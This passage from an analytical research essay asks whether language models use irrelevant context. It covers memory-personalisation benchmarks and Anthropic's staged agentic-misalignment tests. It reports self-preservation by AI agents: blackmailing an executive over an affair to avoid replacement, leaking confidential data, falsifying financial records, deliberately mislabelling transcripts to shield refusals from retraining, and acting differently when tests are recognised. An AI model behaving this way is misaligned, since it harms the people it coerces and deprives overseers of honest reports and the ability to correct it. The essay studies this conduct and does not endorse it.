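We could judge how reasonable the guess is by seeing how adults handle the same remarks. The psychological studies that Shi and colleagues cite suggest that adults share some of the weakness, but lower scores don't show why. Some of those adults may have assumed the added fact was meant to matter, and others may have lost track of the problem or made arithmetic mistakes.

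A useful test would be to give adults and models the GSM-NoOp problems and record which numbers each used, with a short explanation. If half of the adults also subtracted the five small kiwis, the models' answer would look like an ordinary reading of an odd question. If only one in twenty did, good guessing would be a poor explanation for the models' answer.

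## Whether the habit carries over to stored memories and staged safety tests

The fourth premise is that a model treats context nobody chose for the question as if somebody had chosen it. Stored memories are a good test of this because software attaches them automatically. Staged scenarios raise a different concern. Researchers invent them to see whether a model will misbehave, and they write every email the model reads, so a habit of using everything could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in an ordinary inbox.

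### Bad notes and bad use of them

When an assistant mentions a divorce in reply to a question about a schedule, software has attached an irrelevant note and the model has used it. Suppose a memory system stores the fact that Julie has 28 pupils and attaches it to 90 of her next 100 requests, none of which concerns her class. If the model uses the note half the time, 45 answers will mention her pupils. A better search that attached the note to only 10 requests would cut that number to 5. Keeping the original search but switching to a model that used such notes a tenth of the time would cut it to 9.

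Only the part of the problem that the model causes is relevant to the fourth premise. Users who complain about personalised assistants, as Karpathy has, seldom separate that part from the rest, because they see only the answer.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *OP-Bench*. They took long conversations involving 20 speakers, treated each speaker as the user of an assistant, and stored what the speaker had said as memories. A language model then wrote questions that the memories couldn't help with. For instance, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Other questions sounded personal and were meant to tempt the assistant into using an irrelevant memory, as when a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew.

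The researchers tried a plain similarity search and three more elaborate memory systems, each of which could supply up to five notes per question. The prompt didn't encourage the models to use the notes. GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer, with 100 meaning no needless personal references. The table gives the average scores on the 318 questions unrelated to the user.

| Model | No memory | Plain search | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
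|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 70.9 | 38.3 | 26.9 | 33.7 |

Each row uses the same model, so the differences within a row come from the notes. MemU and MemOS, which summarise the user or build a profile, did much worse than the plain search. Perhaps a summary like "the user loves cooking" is easier to work into an answer than a line from an old conversation. On the bait questions, scores with the plain search were lower still, between 40 and 62.

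These scores don't measure how often assistants misuse memories in everyday use. Reviewers compared answers written with and without memories for each of 4,289 candidate questions, and kept only the 1,700 where the answer with memories was worse. The scores are therefore low partly because of how Hu and colleagues chose the questions. The automatic scorer also agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of 0.68.

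The researchers blame both the memory systems and the models. The systems returned notes even when nothing stored resembled the question. The models gave each token of the notes, on average, more than twice as much attention as each token of the question, though attention is only a rough guide to what an answer used. A stricter search wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the notes retrieved for bait questions closely resembled those questions.

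Five methods helped a little by filtering or condensing the notes before the model answered. Some raised scores by up to 20%, but they also lowered scores by up to 8.5% on a separate test of whether the assistant remembered what it should. None brought scores close to those without memory.

### Preferences placed directly in the prompt

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, removed the search from the experiment by putting a user's preference straight into the prompt, followed by a request. They told the model to judge whether the preference applied, then choose whether to ignore it, blend it with general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. People had checked the right choice for each of the 953 test cases.

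The table shows how often people and models made the right choice, depending on what that choice was.

| | Should ignore (%) | Should blend (%) | Should dominate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. When the preference was irrelevant, three of the four models did worse than that, so they were biased toward using it. With three to eight irrelevant preferences in the prompt, people classified 94% of them correctly and the models 26% to 57%. People classified the whole set correctly 75% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

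No search was involved, so the models themselves made these errors, and they made them before writing any answer. On the school maths problems in GSM-IC, LLaMA-2-70B-chat could identify some of the irrelevant sentences that it otherwise used. Here the models misjudged the preference even when asked whether it applied. The relevance assumption could explain this, or the models may be unable to tell which preferences matter.

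The right choice is also partly a matter of opinion, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a user who eats a lot of protein asks for vegetable dishes because a child at home has started to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls and a beef salad. The checkers counted the protein preference as irrelevant, but a parent might not object to the suggestions.

GPT-4.1's answer in another case is harder to defend. A user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a relaxed family drive suitable for children, and the model proposed an unpaved track, a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall and wading up a stream.

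Feng and colleagues trace the errors to what they call attraction bias, which resembles the contextual entrainment that also occurs in base models. When a user asked for a present for a cat, a stored preference made the words "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the model's suggestions shifted toward a party. They say more capable models do worse because those models attend to context more strongly, but the scores only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 with a single irrelevant preference, but the small Qwen model did worst of all.

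They also tried a remedy called RP-Reasoner, which asks the model to compare the possible intentions behind a request. The model ranks the intentions twice, once by how close it estimates the actual wording is to what a person with each intention would have said, and once by how likely it estimates somebody with the preference is to have each intention. It then adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the lowest total. Suppose a fan of music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. If ignoring the preference ranks first both times and blending it with the request ranks second both times, the totals are 2 and 4, so the model ignores the preference.

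Prompting the models to work out what the user wanted raised the share of preferences they handled correctly from 40% to 52% on the benchmark. On failures from a large commercial assistant, the share rose from 55% to 83%, while a simple reminder to judge whether preferences applied lowered it to 24%. The large change from the first prompt counts against the idea that models use stray preferences because they are already making good guesses about what the user wants.

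Both benchmarks fit the fourth premise, since models used notes that nobody had chosen for the request. But they are weak evidence that the habit came from training prompts, because neither compares base models with the assistants made from them. Their proposed causes, aggressive search and attention, would also operate wherever the habit came from.

### The blackmail study

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that same day. In some versions, Alex's instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests, while the company announced a more global strategy in the emails. A run counted as blackmail if the model used the affair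 to try to stop the replacement.

The researchers wrote the emails to make other options look hopeless. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make misbehaviour more likely in two Claude models. Although they included some unrelated company emails, the result is close to a purposive prompt.

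Anthropic varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately, which gave four conditions. For the condition with a conflict but no threat, it reports results from a different temptation, in which a supposed rival company asks the model for confidential blueprints. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of 100 runs in which each misbehaved.

| Model | Threat and conflict: blackmail (%) | Threat only: blackmail (%) | Conflict only: leaked blueprints (%) |
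|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

The fourth condition was a control with no threat and no conflict. No model blackmailed Kyle in it, and the only leak was in one run of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

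Anthropic cautions that the prompts put many important facts next to each other, which may have made blackmail unusually obvious. It adds that a model may have been "inclined to make use of all the information that it was provided" instead of ignoring the emails about the affair. Anthropic thus gives the assumption that all context matters as a reason the blackmail rates might be too high.

### What the control condition can show

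Anthropic says the control tested whether models would blackmail somebody spontaneously "given sensitive personal information". So the affair emails were apparently still in the context, and a compromising fact alone was not enough to produce blackmail.

This rules out only a crude form of the habit. The models in GSM-NoOp used a stray remark when they could find a way to make it matter. Without a threat to Alex, blackmailing Kyle would achieve nothing, so the affair has no more obvious use than the size of Julie's class. Once Kyle plans to replace Alex, the affair is obviously useful as leverage. Removing the threat removes both the motive for blackmail and the reason to think the affair relevant, so the control can't show which of them mattered.

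The control results also cover only blackmail, but a model can use the affair in other ways. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed Kyle's wife, pretending to be an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the entire staff. A model in the control condition might have mentioned the affair harmlessly, perhaps by reminding Kyle to keep private messages off his work account. Counting every answer that mentioned the affair would test the habit better.

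Other results suggest that more than the habit was involved. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, the share of runs with a leak ranged from 2% to 84%, and was lowest when the goal was to put ethical principles first. The model had the chance to leak in every run, so the presence of that chance in the context can't alone explain the difference.

When Anthropic also added instructions that forbade the model to spread personal affairs or use them as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. If the model had used the affair only because it took the emails as a cue to do so, a direct prohibition should have stopped nearly all of the blackmail.

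In a further test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. If it had used the affair because it assumed somebody had planted it, it should have blackmailed him more often when it thought it was being tested, since planted details are more likely in a test. But a model that recognises a test may also recognise which answer the testers hope for, and its written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour.

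### Changing the emails

The most useful experiment would keep the threat and the goal the same and change only the affair. One version could put the emails about the affair next to the news of the replacement, and another could scatter them among 500 routine messages. A third could swap the affair for a private fact that gives no leverage, such as Kyle's cello lessons. If Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 20% when the emails were scattered, their prominence would explain much of the original result, though researchers would have to check that the model had read them. None of the variants Anthropic describes isolates the affair in this way.

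A critic of the study rewrote the emails but changed many things at once. The critic wrote three new versions of the scenario with only a threat of replacement and ran Claude Opus 4 ten times on each. The model resorted to blackmail in 1 of the 30 runs, compared with 86 of 100 in Anthropic's version. One new version left out the affair, so blackmail over it was possible in only 20 runs, but 1 in 20 is still far below 86%.

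In the critic's versions, the company was moving one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model, as a real company might. The characters behaved more professionally, the timetable was less rushed, and Kyle's lover no longer had a surname that led the model to suspect she was related to the chief executive. The critic also thought the new emails might have made it less clear that nobody else could intervene. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate.

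Rewriting the emails nearly eliminated blackmail, but the model still misbehaved in about half of the runs. It often told other employees about the affair, and it invented technical problems to argue against the change.

The system prompt had also told the model to analyse its situation and what it meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the critic deleted this instruction from one of the versions with the affair, the signs of self-preservation disappeared in all ten runs, and the model tried to help the change succeed. But the same deletion didn't stop the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario. The instruction seems to have mattered only in combination with other details, and the samples are too small to identify which.

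### The follow-up of summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new scenarios tested on newer models. In most of them, an automated auditor plays the other characters over many turns, and the model finds the facts by opening files and reading messages. That is closer to ordinary work than a prompt that lists everything at once. But the researchers still wrote the files, and they warn that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were testing at the time.

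In one scenario, Marcus, the founder of a startup that is closing down, asks an agent on his laptop to tell investors how much money is left. The files show a $35,000 transfer to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she has approved the figure. In the main example, GPT-5.5 read about the transfer and the instruction only after it had sent the notice. When an investor questioned the figure, it drafted a reply that left out the transfer. When Marcus later asked it to tidy the file, it replaced the line about the transfer.

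A model that assumed every supplied fact mattered should have raised the transfer and the lawyer's instruction as soon as it read about them. In other runs GPT-5.5 refused, or warned the lawyer and the investors without telling Marcus, but it altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. Incriminating facts in the context evidently don't push a model toward one response, and a model sometimes fails by giving them too little weight.

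Another scenario comes closer to changing a single detail. A model reads a transcript in which an assistant refuses an operator's request, and has to label the assistant compliant or non-compliant, so the right label is always non-compliant. In one version, the prompt says that developers will use the non-compliant transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers to this version, and in 27.8% when Lynch and colleagues removed that sentence. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against transcripts labelled compliant, the error rate was 16.7%.

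The sentence about training doesn't change the right label, so by the removal test it is a distractor, and the model used it. But the pattern of errors suggests a motive, because they were common when a truthful label would have discouraged refusals, and several Claude models wrote that they wanted to protect such refusals. On the version where Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of answers, GPT-5.5 did so in only 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. If every assistant had learned to act on whatever its context contained, the sentence should have affected them too. The comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues those models tend to treat as morally important.

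In a third scenario, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic learns that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The assistant can see an outside audit team and a channel shared with other companies. The researchers admit that this made outside disclosure an obvious option, although no character suggested it. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed confidential information in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the other six never did.

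None of these experiments resolves Anthropic's caveat about the affair emails, because none varies how many compromising facts a model reads or how prominent they are. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has made substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. But when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. A low rate on the original scenario may therefore partly reflect the model recognising the test.

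### Planted facts and real inboxes

The habit could make staged tests exaggerate the danger. A scenario that presents a model with a threat, a secret and a deadline measures what the model does once it has connected them. Suppose one email agent in 100 ever comes across both a plan to replace it and a secret about the person responsible, and one in ten of those connects the two, because hundreds of routine messages lie between them. Even if 96% of the agents that made the connection resorted to blackmail, only about one agent in 1,000 would do so. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

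But real inboxes contain affairs, disputes and confidential files that nobody planted, and an agent that reads all of a company's email will come across some. If a model tends to use whatever it finds, that tendency is dangerous even if the model has no wish to survive, because the person it blackmails is harmed either way. Lynch and colleagues point to an incident outside the laboratory in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the matplotlib software library who had rejected its code. They present the attack as an attempt to force the maintainer to reverse the decision.

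Companies that deploy agents can reduce the risk without knowing the cause. Anthropic recommends checking whether an agent can read more than the people it deals with need to know, and requiring a person's approval before any action that can't be undone. Model developers need to know the cause, because training a model on prompts that contain irrelevant facts might weaken a habit of using everything in the prompt but would do little about a motive to avoid being replaced.
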